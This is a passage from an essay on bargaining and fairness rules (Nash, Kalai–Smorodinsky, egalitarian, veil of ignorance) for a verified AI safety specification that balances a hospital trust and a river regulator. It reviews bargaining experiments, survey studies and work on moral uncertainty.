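Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided that assumption by having players bargain over lottery tickets, a design economists call a binary lottery game. Each player had a personal cash prize, and each pair bargained over how to divide 100 tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own prize and otherwise won nothing. If the pair failed to agree, neither could win. Each player can only win or lose, as with a yes/no requirement, so a player's share of the tickets is their utility. Changing the size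 of a prize changes only the unit in which that utility is measured.

The grid's parties are in much the same position. The trust's prize is an uninterrupted year, the regulator's is a year without a breach, and each policy gives each party a chance of winning its prize. The size of a prize corresponds to how much is at stake in the requirement, such as the number of patients at risk, which the table of chances leaves out. The main differences are that the grid's parties start from a baseline above zero and that their chances needn't add up to one.

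In one of the 1979 games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give each player 50 lottery tickets. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that in the eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the average difference was just 2.5 tickets. In the 11 pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received about 35 more tickets than the other. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50.

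The effect seems to be specific to money. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment that stated the prizes in chips with a cash value. Agreements hardly changed when players learned only how many chips the other player could win, but shifted as before when they also learned what those chips were worth.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tried to find out whose knowledge mattered. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and the experimenters varied who knew both. The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew. The experimenters also varied whether the players had been told who knew what. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the rates of disagreement:

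| Who knew both prizes | Players told who knew what | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't be sure of that. A demand for extra tickets may then have looked like greed to the $20 player. If the trust and the regulator are going to argue about how much each has at stake, they would probably do better to share that information before talks begin.

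A defender of Nash could reply that these players cared about each other's winnings as well as their own. In that case, a player's tickets do not fully measure that player's utility, and the results don't refute rescaling invariance. But a table of each party's own chances would then leave out the parties' concern for each other's results. The designers would have to encode that concern or expect the parties to raise it later.

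Roth and Malouf then showed that people equalise the quantities they can observe. In their 1982 experiment, 46 pairs divided chips. In two of the four games, one player could have up to 150 chips and the other at most 75 or 60. The Nash rule would give the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5. Players who knew only the value of their own chips mostly settled on 50 chips each. When both knew that one player's chips were worth three times as much as the other's, the average agreement was roughly halfway between equal chips and equal money.

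So showing the parties a table of chances may itself lead them to equalise those chances, which on the grid means 0.74 each. None of the four rules chooses this outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule comes closest, at about (0.676, 0.783), and the egalitarian rule is furthest away, at (0.49, 0.84).

However, people rarely insist on equality when it helps nobody. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, one player could have up to a 60% chance of a prize and the other up to 30%, and raising one player's chance didn't lower the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose (60%, 30%) and one chose (30%, 30%). This supports the leximin rule over a strictly egalitarian one. It also suggests that most people would accept policy G, which helps the trust much more than the regulator but leaves both better off than today.

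### When one party has a better fallback

In all these games, both players received the same amount if they failed to agree. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, also varied this fallback payoff. They recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could send text messages and make as many offers as they liked. The hens laid eggs, which the experimenters bought for a cent or a yen each. Across 12 versions of the task, some players had hens that laid twice as many eggs, some had a better fallback, and some paid a heavy tax on earnings above a limit.

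About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of those agreements distributed every hen. When the two positions were identical, 86% of the pairs in Paris and 93% in Tokyo split the hens equally. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs, that player typically got 50 hens and the other got 100, which equalised their earnings and again violated rescaling invariance.

The taxes tested two other axioms. A tax that left the usual agreement available did not significantly change earnings, as contraction independence requires. A tax that ruled out the usual agreement reduced the taxed player's earnings, which is consistent with individual monotonicity.

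In one version, the stronger player could earn 180 without an agreement (the fallback) and the weaker player could earn 30, while an equal split gave them 100 each. Every rule that treats the fallback as a minimum forbids this split. The biggest surprise was that just over half of the agreements left someone with less than their fallback. Often the weaker player opened by proposing equal earnings and refused to accept less. Such agreements became rare when an equal split would have required the stronger player to give up 62% or more of their fallback.

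Even when players respected the fallbacks, they gave them little weight. If one player's fallback rises by 10 hens, the Nash rule gives that player five more. Navarro and Veszteg estimate that the player actually got about one more in most versions and about three more in the most unequal ones. They cite experiments by Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich that found an increase of about 3.5.

The deal-me-out rule came closest, on average, to the observed agreements. It gives both players equal earnings unless that would leave one below their fallback, in which case that player gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted poorly.

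Applied to chances of success on the grid, deal-me-out gives each party 0.74, because both are then above their baselines. If the regulator's baseline were 0.80 instead of 0.60, the rule would give it 0.80 and the trust 0.65, which is B. The egalitarian rule gives the regulator full credit for its higher baseline, so it sets the regulator's chance at 0.84 even at the current baseline of 0.60. The experiments suggest that the trust would resist this. But the experimenters assigned the fallbacks at random, and a regulator that had spent years cleaning up a river might defend its baseline more firmly than a student defends a fallback received by chance.

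### Equality against a larger total

When people split a dollar, dividing it equally doesn't reduce the total. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) studied bargaining in which choosing equal payoffs could mean a smaller total. Their 112 participants each played 22 games, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. Every game offered two or three fixed contracts, and each pair had two minutes to choose one by chatting and clicking.

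When the equal contract also had the largest total, almost every pair chose it. Fewer pairs chose it as the experimenters lowered its payoffs, and in some games more than half chose an unequal contract. Pairs also chose unequal contracts more often when the larger payoff was raised, even though this increased the inequality. They strongly tended to avoid the equal contract when another contract paid both players more.

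The same games cast doubt on contraction independence. Suppose two players can choose among three contracts, which pay (50, 50), (40, 120) and (120, 40) points. The products of the two payoffs are 2,500, 4,800 and 4,800, so the Nash rule picks one of the unequal contracts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (50, 50), because an unequal contract gives one player only a third of their best possible payoff. If the experimenters remove (120, 40), both rules pick (40, 120).

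In most of the games, pairs chose the equal contract more often when it lay between two unequal contracts, which made it look like a compromise. This pattern violates contraction independence, because removing an option that a pair would not have chosen shouldn't make the equal contract less attractive. Galeotti and colleagues point out that Nydegger and Owen's test of the axiom was weak because the equal split in that experiment also had the largest total.

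The Nash rule picks B from the grid's policies whether or not the designers list A, but people asked to approve B may accept it more readily when they see it between A and C. A party that wants B therefore has a reason to keep A on the list, even if nobody would choose A.

Galeotti and colleagues also found that when two unequal contracts mirrored each other, many pairs improvised a lottery by playing rock-paper-scissors in the chat. The result wasn't binding, but losers almost always accepted it. Pairs almost never used such a lottery when there was only one unequal contract. A coin toss between two policies that favour opposite sides may therefore be easier to defend than the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery on the grid, in which B is chosen 21 times in 23.

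### Judgements by people with nothing to gain

Bargainers want money for themselves, so their agreements may reveal little about what they think is fair. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, gave division problems to people who had no stake in the answer. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University, who each had five minutes to answer one problem at the end of their entrance examination.

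In the basic problem, Jones and Smith must share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they value only for the vitamin they contain. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from either. Smith should clearly get all the avocados, which leaves the grapefruit to divide. If the baseline is that each person gets nothing, the utilitarian and Nash rules give all 12 grapefruit to Jones. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give Jones 8 and Smith 4, so that each gets 800 milligrams.

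Other respondents saw the same numbers with different meanings. In one version, the numbers were the most each man would pay, in cents, for a pound of fruit. In another, they were each man's beliefs about the vitamins in the fruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also lowered Smith's number in some versions.

| Meaning of the numbers | Smith's number | Respondents | Chose equal amounts | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
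|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Need | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Need | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Taste | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Taste | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |
| Belief | 50 | 145 | 51% | 7% |

Lowering Smith's number from 50 to 20 only changes the unit of Smith's utility, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, which leaves Jones with 800 milligrams and Smith with 320. Only 7% of respondents chose this division when the numbers stood for needs. Most gave Smith four more grapefruit, so that each man got 400 milligrams. These respondents clearly rejected rescaling invariance, though they had nothing to gain from doing so.

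But respondents' support for equality had limits. When Smith's number fell to 9.1, equal amounts would have left Jones with only two grapefruit, and most respondents preferred to give Jones more. When the numbers stood for tastes, few would compensate Smith for enjoying fruit less. In the version about beliefs, a third of respondents split both fruits equally, although each man would have preferred a different division.

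In a further problem, the utilities still represented needs, but the biology changed. Jones now needed some vitamin from the avocados to make use of the grapefruit, and Smith needed only the avocados. The feasible set of utilities was the same as in the basic problem, but the share of respondents choosing 800 each fell from 82% to 37%. Another 38% chose an outcome that gave Jones 1,200 and Smith 600. That outcome equally divides the avocados, the only fruit both men could use.

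None of the four rules can treat these problems differently, because they use only the feasible set and the baseline. For the grid, people may therefore accept or reject the same pair of chances depending on the reasons behind the requirements. The trust will probably get more sympathy if it describes an uninterrupted supply as something patients need than as something managers want. Since a description can change people's answers this much, each party has an incentive to present its wishes as needs.

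### Why agreements and judgements differ

Surveys and bargaining experiments each have a weakness that the other partly avoids. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), who also ran a questionnaire, acknowledge the common criticism that questionnaires give people too little incentive to answer carefully. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that their respondents would divide real fruit in the same way. But they got similar answers from economists and graduate students, and argued that a theory of justice should give more weight to judgements than to behaviour.

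People may agree to a result they think is unfair because they expect the other side to insist on it. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with 25 games in which one player could win $40 and the other $10. For the first 15 games, some players unknowingly faced a computer. In one group, the program's play led $10 players to expect about 80% of the lottery tickets and $40 players to expect about 20%. In another group, it led both to expect half. The players then bargained with other members of their own group, and each could see the results of the other's last five games against the computer.

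Players with different expectations got different payoffs, although the prizes and the rules were the same. An agreement can therefore last because everyone expects it to, whatever its merits. If the first few safe-AI systems used the Nash rule, people might come to accept it because they expect it, which would make the rule easier to use but no fairer.

What people know also affects how fairly they behave. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can only accept or refuse. When both players knew the total, their shares differed by about 10 percentage points on average. When either player didn't know it, the difference roughly doubled. The grid's regulator could be the uninformed player if only the trust understood how much the AI system might improve the hospital's supply. A published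 table of verified chances would help inform the regulator.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The Paris participants earned about €11 each plus a show-up fee, and most other participants were students playing for similar sums. Equal earnings are also an obvious settlement for two strangers with a few minutes to agree on a single number, whereas a hospital trust and a regulator will have months, advisers and several numbers to agree on. The failure of rescaling invariance is the most secure result, because it appears in face-to-face bargaining, anonymous bargaining, two distant cities and surveys, while the evidence on contraction independence is mixed.

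The experiments also involved only two parties at a time, so they can't show whether people would accept the large influence that the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give to a lone outlier among a thousand. Binary lottery games can be extended to groups. In *Language effects on bargaining*, for example, which used a setup very close to the designers' table, each option gave every group member a chance of winning a cash prize that depended on the member's role, and members knew only their own chances.

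### Risks instead of prizes

The participants in these studies divided good things, whereas a safety specification often divides risks of harm. That difference could reverse the results, because equalising money favours a different player when the players divide losses. In Roth and Murnighan's game, equal expected winnings would give the $20 player 20 tickets and the $5 player 80, which is $4 each. Now suppose both players already have their prizes and are dividing the chances of keeping them. Equal expected losses would give the $20 player 80 tickets and the $5 player 20, so that each expects to lose $4.

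The same thing happens on the grid. Suppose the parties agree that an interrupted supply is four times as bad as a breach of the river's limit. If they try to equalise the expected benefits of success, the closest they can get is A, which leaves the trust at 0.25. If they instead equalise the expected losses from failure, they choose C with probability 6/7 and B otherwise, which gives about (0.907, 0.629). Most people would probably find the second outcome more reasonable, but none of these experiments tested that.

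Participants in the bargaining experiments also didn't put other people at risk. Navarro and Veszteg's stronger players gave up their own money when they accepted less than their fallback for the sake of equality, whereas a trust that did the same would give up its patients' safety. When pairs failed to agree, it was usually because the weaker player refused to earn less than the other. In the grid case, a refusal like that would leave the hospital's patients, who took no part in the talks, with the power cuts they have today.

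In surveys such as Yaari and Bar-Hillel's, outsiders choose for others, which is closer to what the trust's managers do. But Jones and Smith, the recipients in that survey, know all the facts and share only fruit, and no choice the respondent makes harms their friends or neighbours. In veil-of-ignorance experiments, which the section on agreeing the rule describes, participants have a stake but don't know which side they will be on. The designers could also run a binary lottery game in which representatives bargain over other participants' chances of keeping money those participants already have, and then ask them whether they accept the result.

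## Bargaining between moral theories

A single person can face the same problem as the designers. Someone deciding what to eat may think there is a 60% chance that eating meat is harmless and a 40% chance that it is as bad as cannibalism. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. The person has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories and has to choose one action even though the theories disagree.

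The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Here that means eating meat, even if the person would enjoy a vegetarian meal almost as much. The result also depends on how people count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it, and who gives the other 10% to egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so this person would follow egoism under the rule.

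The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. This is the utilitarian rule with theories as the parties and credences as the weights, so it needs a common unit of choiceworthiness across theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of halving average well-being in order to quadruple the population. Average utilitarianism implies that this is wrong and total utilitarianism implies that it is wrong not to do it, but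 there is no obvious way to tell which wrong would be greater.

### Theories as parties

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) avoids that comparison by treating the theories as parties to a bargain. It assumes that each theory ranks lotteries as expected-utility theory requires, which gives each theory cardinal utilities. The agent then applies the weighted Nash rule, using its credence in each theory as that theory's exponent.

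Splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't change the result, because if x is the theory's gain, multiplying ten copies of x^0.09 gives x^0.9. The egoist therefore no longer wins by default.

Suppose there are only two options, each theory favours a different one, and the baseline is each theory's worst option. The rule then picks each option with a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. This changes if there is also a good compromise option. For example, if three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two theories, the rule always picks the middle one when the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

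The trust and the regulator have a natural baseline, because the grid will go on running somehow if they don't agree. Talks between theories are only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the agent has to choose a baseline that leads to sensible verdicts. They consider several:

- the lowest utility that each theory assigns to any available option
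- the lowest utility that each theory assigns to any Pareto-optimal option
- a lottery over which theory decides alone, with the credences as the chances
- something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

One of their examples shows why the choice matters. A grant-maker has four applications and is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

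| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory gives any reason to fund the rat experiments. With equal credences, if the baseline comes only from the Pareto-optimal proposals, it is (10, 0), and eradication wins because its product of gains is 45 and the others' products are zero. If the baseline comes from all four proposals, it is (−50, 0), and cash transfers beat eradication by 600 to 585. Including the rat experiments therefore changes which proposal wins, even though they had no chance of being funded. The relative utilitarian rule has the same fault if it takes each theory's range from all four proposals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see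 a reason to leave out options that are worse for one theory and better for none.

### Where the match fails

Unlike the trust, a moral theory can't complain that a rule treats it unfairly. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord report this objection to their own approach and say they disagree among themselves about how far it succeeds. If it succeeds, some of the usual arguments for a fair bargain don't apply when one person is weighing moral theories, and bargaining between those theories needs another justification.

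One possible advantage of bargaining is that it resists what philosophers call fanaticism. About ten billion billion insects are alive at any time. Someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing might still find that their expected suffering outweighs everything else, and would then have to devote a lifetime to relieving it. The Nash rule is invariant to rescaling, so multiplying one theory's stakes by a million does not change the outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake, so this advantage is uncertain.

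Moral theories can't refuse an agreement, so a philosopher is free to choose a baseline for their bargaining that no real party would accept. When a real party such as a regulator is bargaining, its ability to refuse rules out any agreement that leaves it worse off than it is today.

Theories also cannot misreport their utilities, because the agent fills in the table. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules as ways of rescaling utilities before adding them, and reports that no such method is immune to lying unless one party is a dictator. Lying is therefore a much greater concern when a hospital supplies its own numbers than when a person weighs theories.

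Credences and weights also have different bases. A good moral argument can shift credence from one theory to another, but it can't change how many people live along the river, so the grid's parties must find some other basis for their weights.

### Delegates, shares and equal say

An older proposal replaces the formula with an imaginary parliament. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. But in fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option that almost every delegate dislikes can't win by luck.

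In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that vertebrates count too, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. The theory she finds most credible recommends the pie, while the clams are most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because none of the delegates would strongly object to it. That is a judgement about how the delegates would bargain, and they acknowledge that specifying the parliament fully might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Their lottery also works only if the delegates never learn that it is a pretence, and the trust and the regulator would notice after a few votes.

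Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use credences to set the baseline rather than to set the exponents. They give each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence, and the baseline is what happens if an imagined representative of each theory spends its share separately. They then use the ordinary Nash rule, with equal exponents, to choose among any deals that improve on this baseline. Plant (2022) explored a similar division of resources earlier, in *Wheeling and dealing*.

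Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. Each theory rates its own charity five times as highly per dollar as the other. If the two theories share a unit, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens has one of 2.6, so maximising expected choiceworthiness sends the whole budget to deworming. Under the proposal of Kaczmarek and colleagues, the donor splits the budget 60 to 40, because no trade would improve on that split according to both theories. They point out that some large philanthropists already divide their money in roughly this way.

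Bargaining helps when splitting the budget between theories would fund programmes that cancel each other out. Suppose another donor gives equal credence to a theory that favours helping people have children and one that favours preventing births. Under each theory, spending the whole budget on its own favourite programme is worth 10, on the other theory's favourite −10, and on malaria nets 3. Splitting the budget equally between the two favourites is worth 0 under both theories, so spending it all on nets is better under both.

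When the options are indivisible, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of a share of the budget. Sometimes the representatives then agree on a compromise that removes the need for a draw. If they can't, someone with 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version, in which the agent takes the action with the highest chance. Designers who don't want to draw lots over a hospital's electricity could do the same, but the losing party would then have no chance of getting the electricity.

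Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord return to adding up utilities, but first rescale each theory's utilities to have the same variance, so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it depends on how all the options are spread out and not only on the best and worst. They think that setting every theory's best option to 1 and worst to 0 doesn't give equal influence. They imagine someone with 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. Equal ranges make one lie as bad as those ten billion lives, so this person must not lie to a murderer at the door even to save their family. Equalising the variance gives the theory about lying less weight, because that theory puts nearly every option at one end of its range or the other.

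For policies A, B and C on the grid, this method gives each 0.10 for the regulator about 2.3 times the weight of 0.10 for the trust, and B has the highest total. But the result depends on how many policies of each kind the list contains. B still wins if someone adds a useless policy that gives (0.25, 0.40), but adding a second policy with the same numbers lowers the regulator's advantage from about 1.53 to 1.40, and C wins. A duplicate policy has no effect under the relative utilitarian rule.

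Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's preferred remedy is to calculate the variance over all the decisions an agent might ever face, weighted by how likely the agent initially thought each one was. This also prevents the agent from choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. They accept that the method would be hard to use. The grid's parties would need to agree on probabilities for policies that nobody has proposed.

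### One decision or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a more serious problem with the Nash rule, which they illustrate with two unrelated choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The numbers are each combination's value under total utilitarianism, then under common-sense morality.

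| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to help the homeless or reduce extinction risk. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common sense strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If Jenny considers both choices together, with a baseline of (−10, −10), the Nash bargaining solution is to let the two die and reduce extinction risk. This follows each theory's preference on the issue that matters more to it, and each theory gains 19 out of a possible 20.

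If she considers the choices separately, the rule applies to only two options each time and can't take into account which issue matters more to which theory. Following it means tossing a coin for each choice. Each theory's expected gain falls to 10, and there is a one in four chance that she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which both theories rank far below the compromise.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether the agent considers issues together or separately, provided the theories treat the issues as separable and their units stay fixed. The Nash rule, by contrast, loses information when the agent divides up the problem. Considering every choice in one's life at once would avoid this, but nobody can do that, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma with their moral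 parliament and settle for using common sense to choose which decisions to bring before it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping isn't arbitrary if it contains all the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one problem. But nobody can decide today on a plan for every contingency in the rest of their life. This reply seems reasonable, although it makes the right action depend on how much a person can keep in mind.

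The designers of a safety specification can use much the same test, because they can group together whatever they can specify and verify. Suppose the grid's AI needs one rule for summer and another for winter. In summer, cutting output on hot days would raise the regulator's chance by 0.20, and keeping output steady would raise the trust's by 0.02. In winter, running spare stations would raise the trust's chance by 0.30, and shutting them down would raise the regulator's by 0.02. Assume the gains from the two seasons can be added together.

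If the parties apply the Nash rule to each season separately, they toss a coin both times, and the expected gains are 0.16 for the trust and 0.11 for the regulator. If they bargain over whole-year policies, they cut output in summer and run the spare stations in winter, and the trust gains 0.30 and the regulator 0.20. Both would therefore lose nearly half of these gains by bargaining requirement by requirement.

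Whole policies take more work to verify than individual decisions, because ten yes/no decisions produce 1,024 combinations and the designers may be able to prove bounds for only some of them. It still makes sense to bargain jointly over the issues on which the parties' priorities differ most, since those offer the most room for trade.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the Nash rule treats chance. Many donors who are unsure between two causes want to split their money. The Nash rule can recommend a split, but it ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole budget just as highly if each theory's expected utility is the same under both. Few of those donors would be equally happy with the toss.

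For these two reasons, the 2019 draft tentatively ranked the bargaining approach below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which rescales each theory's utilities by their spread. The published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), is more favourable to bargaining and leaves open which of the two is better.

### The same options from a worse baseline

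A debate about using the Nash rule to combine worldviews produced a simple example of how much the baseline matters. One worldview counts suffering everywhere, and the other cares mainly about what happens nearby. There are two options, and for now lotteries between them are not allowed. The global worldview's gains are listed first.

| Baseline | Option 1 | Option 2 | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|
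| The world as it is | (2, 10), product 20 | (4, 6), product 24 | Option 2 |
| The worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12), product 120,024 | (10,004, 8), product 80,032 | Option 1 |

The options are the same in both rows. Relative to the present, moving from option 1 to option 2 doubles the global worldview's gain and cuts the local one's by 40%. Relative to the worst outcome, the same move raises the global worldview's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the local one's by a third. The worldview with more to lose in a catastrophe therefore has less influence over everything else. A small shift can reverse the choice. If only the global worldview's baseline moves, the two options tie when that baseline is 1 lower than today, and option 1 wins below that. The effect remains if lotteries are allowed, because the rule then moves from a three in four chance of option 2 to certainty of option 1.

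A distant baseline can bring back fanaticism. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a theory that rates X above Y by 1 and 1% credence in a theory that favours Y. If each theory's baseline is its worse option, Y gets a 1% chance. If the first theory's baseline is instead 1,000 below Y, choosing Y reduces that theory's gain over its baseline by only about 0.1%, and the rule picks Y with certainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition that covers cases of this kind.

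People writing safety specifications may be drawn to a catastrophic baseline because they want to prevent catastrophe. On the grid, the worst-state version of the Nash rule showed that such a baseline strongly favours the trust, which would readily describe it as the cautious choice. The parties should therefore agree on the baseline before the verifier fills in the table, while neither can calculate what each candidate baseline would be worth to it.

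## How parties can agree on the rule itself

Once the verifier has filled in the table, choosing a rule means choosing an outcome. The hospital trust does best under the utilitarian rule, followed by the Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian rules. The river regulator ranks them in the opposite order. All four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so no change of rule helps both parties, and each has an incentive to argue that the rule it prefers is the fair one.

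The parties might still agree on a rule if they could choose it without knowing whom each rule favours, or if they negotiated the choice under a separate procedure.

### Choosing behind a veil

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which someone chooses an arrangement without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used it, but according to Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Harsanyi held that everyone's well-being counts equally, while Rawls held that only the well-being of the worst off matters.

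Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each party and maximises expected utility. On the grid, the chooser picks C, which has the largest total utility and therefore the highest average. The equal chances give each party equal weight, whereas Harsanyi's aggregation theorem leaves the weights open. The argument depends on this assumption of equal chances and on the chooser being able to compare how bad an interrupted year is for the trust with how bad a breach is for the regulator. That comparison requires a common unit, which the parties may lack.

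Rawls rejected the assumption of equal chances. He argued that someone who has no basis for assigning odds, might land in an intolerable position, and would have to live with the choice should make the worst position as good as possible. On the grid, that gives each party 0.74. A chooser who might turn out to be the trust has no reason to give the regulator credit for its better starting point, so this argument doesn't support the egalitarian rule, which gives that credit and leaves the trust at 0.49.

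Buchak takes an intermediate position, giving more weight to the relatively worse off than to the relatively better off. On the grid, C remains the choice as long as the worse-off party gets less than 60% of the weight. Above 60%, the choice changes to the option that gives each party 0.74.

In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore has the parties bargain behind the veil, where each has an even chance of turning out to be the trust or the regulator. If an outside authority will enforce the deal, they accept C for the same reason as Harsanyi's chooser. If nobody will enforce it, whoever turns out to be the regulator demands a new draw, because the regulator gains nothing from C. Only a deal that gives both positions the same gain avoids this demand, so the parties agree on the egalitarian outcome, (0.49, 0.84).

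In Binmore's account, social convention sets the unit for comparing the parties' gains. He argues that conventions shift over time until the result matches that of ordinary Nash bargaining. For the two to match on the grid, the convention would have to count a gain of 0.10 for the regulator twice as much as the same gain for the trust. B would then equalise the gains and also have the largest total. If he is right, the veil adds little to ordinary Nash bargaining.

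A verified specification is unusually easy to enforce against an AI system, since the system can't run without the proof. But the specification doesn't stop the regulator from revoking a power station's permit to discharge warm water. The designers should therefore be wary of any argument for C that relies on enforcement.

Rawls also meant his argument for the basic institutions of a society, not for every contract between two organisations. Gabriel argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems increasingly shape those institutions, so norms of distributive justice apply to these systems, including attention to the worst-off members of society. A national electricity grid seems a good candidate for such an institution. However, the worst-off people are probably some of the hospital's patients, who have no column in the table.

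### What people choose behind a veil

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, two political scientists, began testing these arguments in the 1980s. They asked groups of five students to discuss four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between top and bottom.

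Each group had to agree on a rule before a random draw assigned its members to income classes, which determined their pay. Most groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, the rule Rawls would have expected them to choose.

On the grid, the result of the guaranteed-minimum principle depends on the minimum:

| Minimum for each party | Trust | Regulator |
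|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or less | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Depending on where the minimum is set, the principle can match Harsanyi's choice, Rawls's, or something in between. Each extra 0.01 for the regulator means 0.015 less for the trust, so the parties would argue about the minimum instead of the principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups also had to set a minimum, but they did so before anyone knew who would need it.

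*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total and real money at stake. In the task that Google DeepMind (2023) describes, each participant harvested trees alongside three computer players, and some players had much sparser fields than others. An AI assistant could either work mainly in the dense fields, which raised the group's total harvest, or help the players with sparse fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose the principle the assistant would follow, and others chose behind the veil, without knowing their field.

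Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the assistant that helped the worst off, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference in choices. Weidinger and colleagues then told participants their positions and let them choose again. Those who first chose behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when they would have gained more by changing it.

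These results seem to conflict with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, but the two sets of experiments offered different options. Weidinger and colleagues offered a principle that maximised the total and one that favoured the worst off, but no intermediate principle with a guaranteed minimum. Someone who wanted both a decent minimum and a high average might well have chosen the one that favoured the worst off. Both sets of experiments therefore indicate that few people behind a veil want to maximise the total regardless of what happens to the worst off, but they don't establish how much more priority people would give them.

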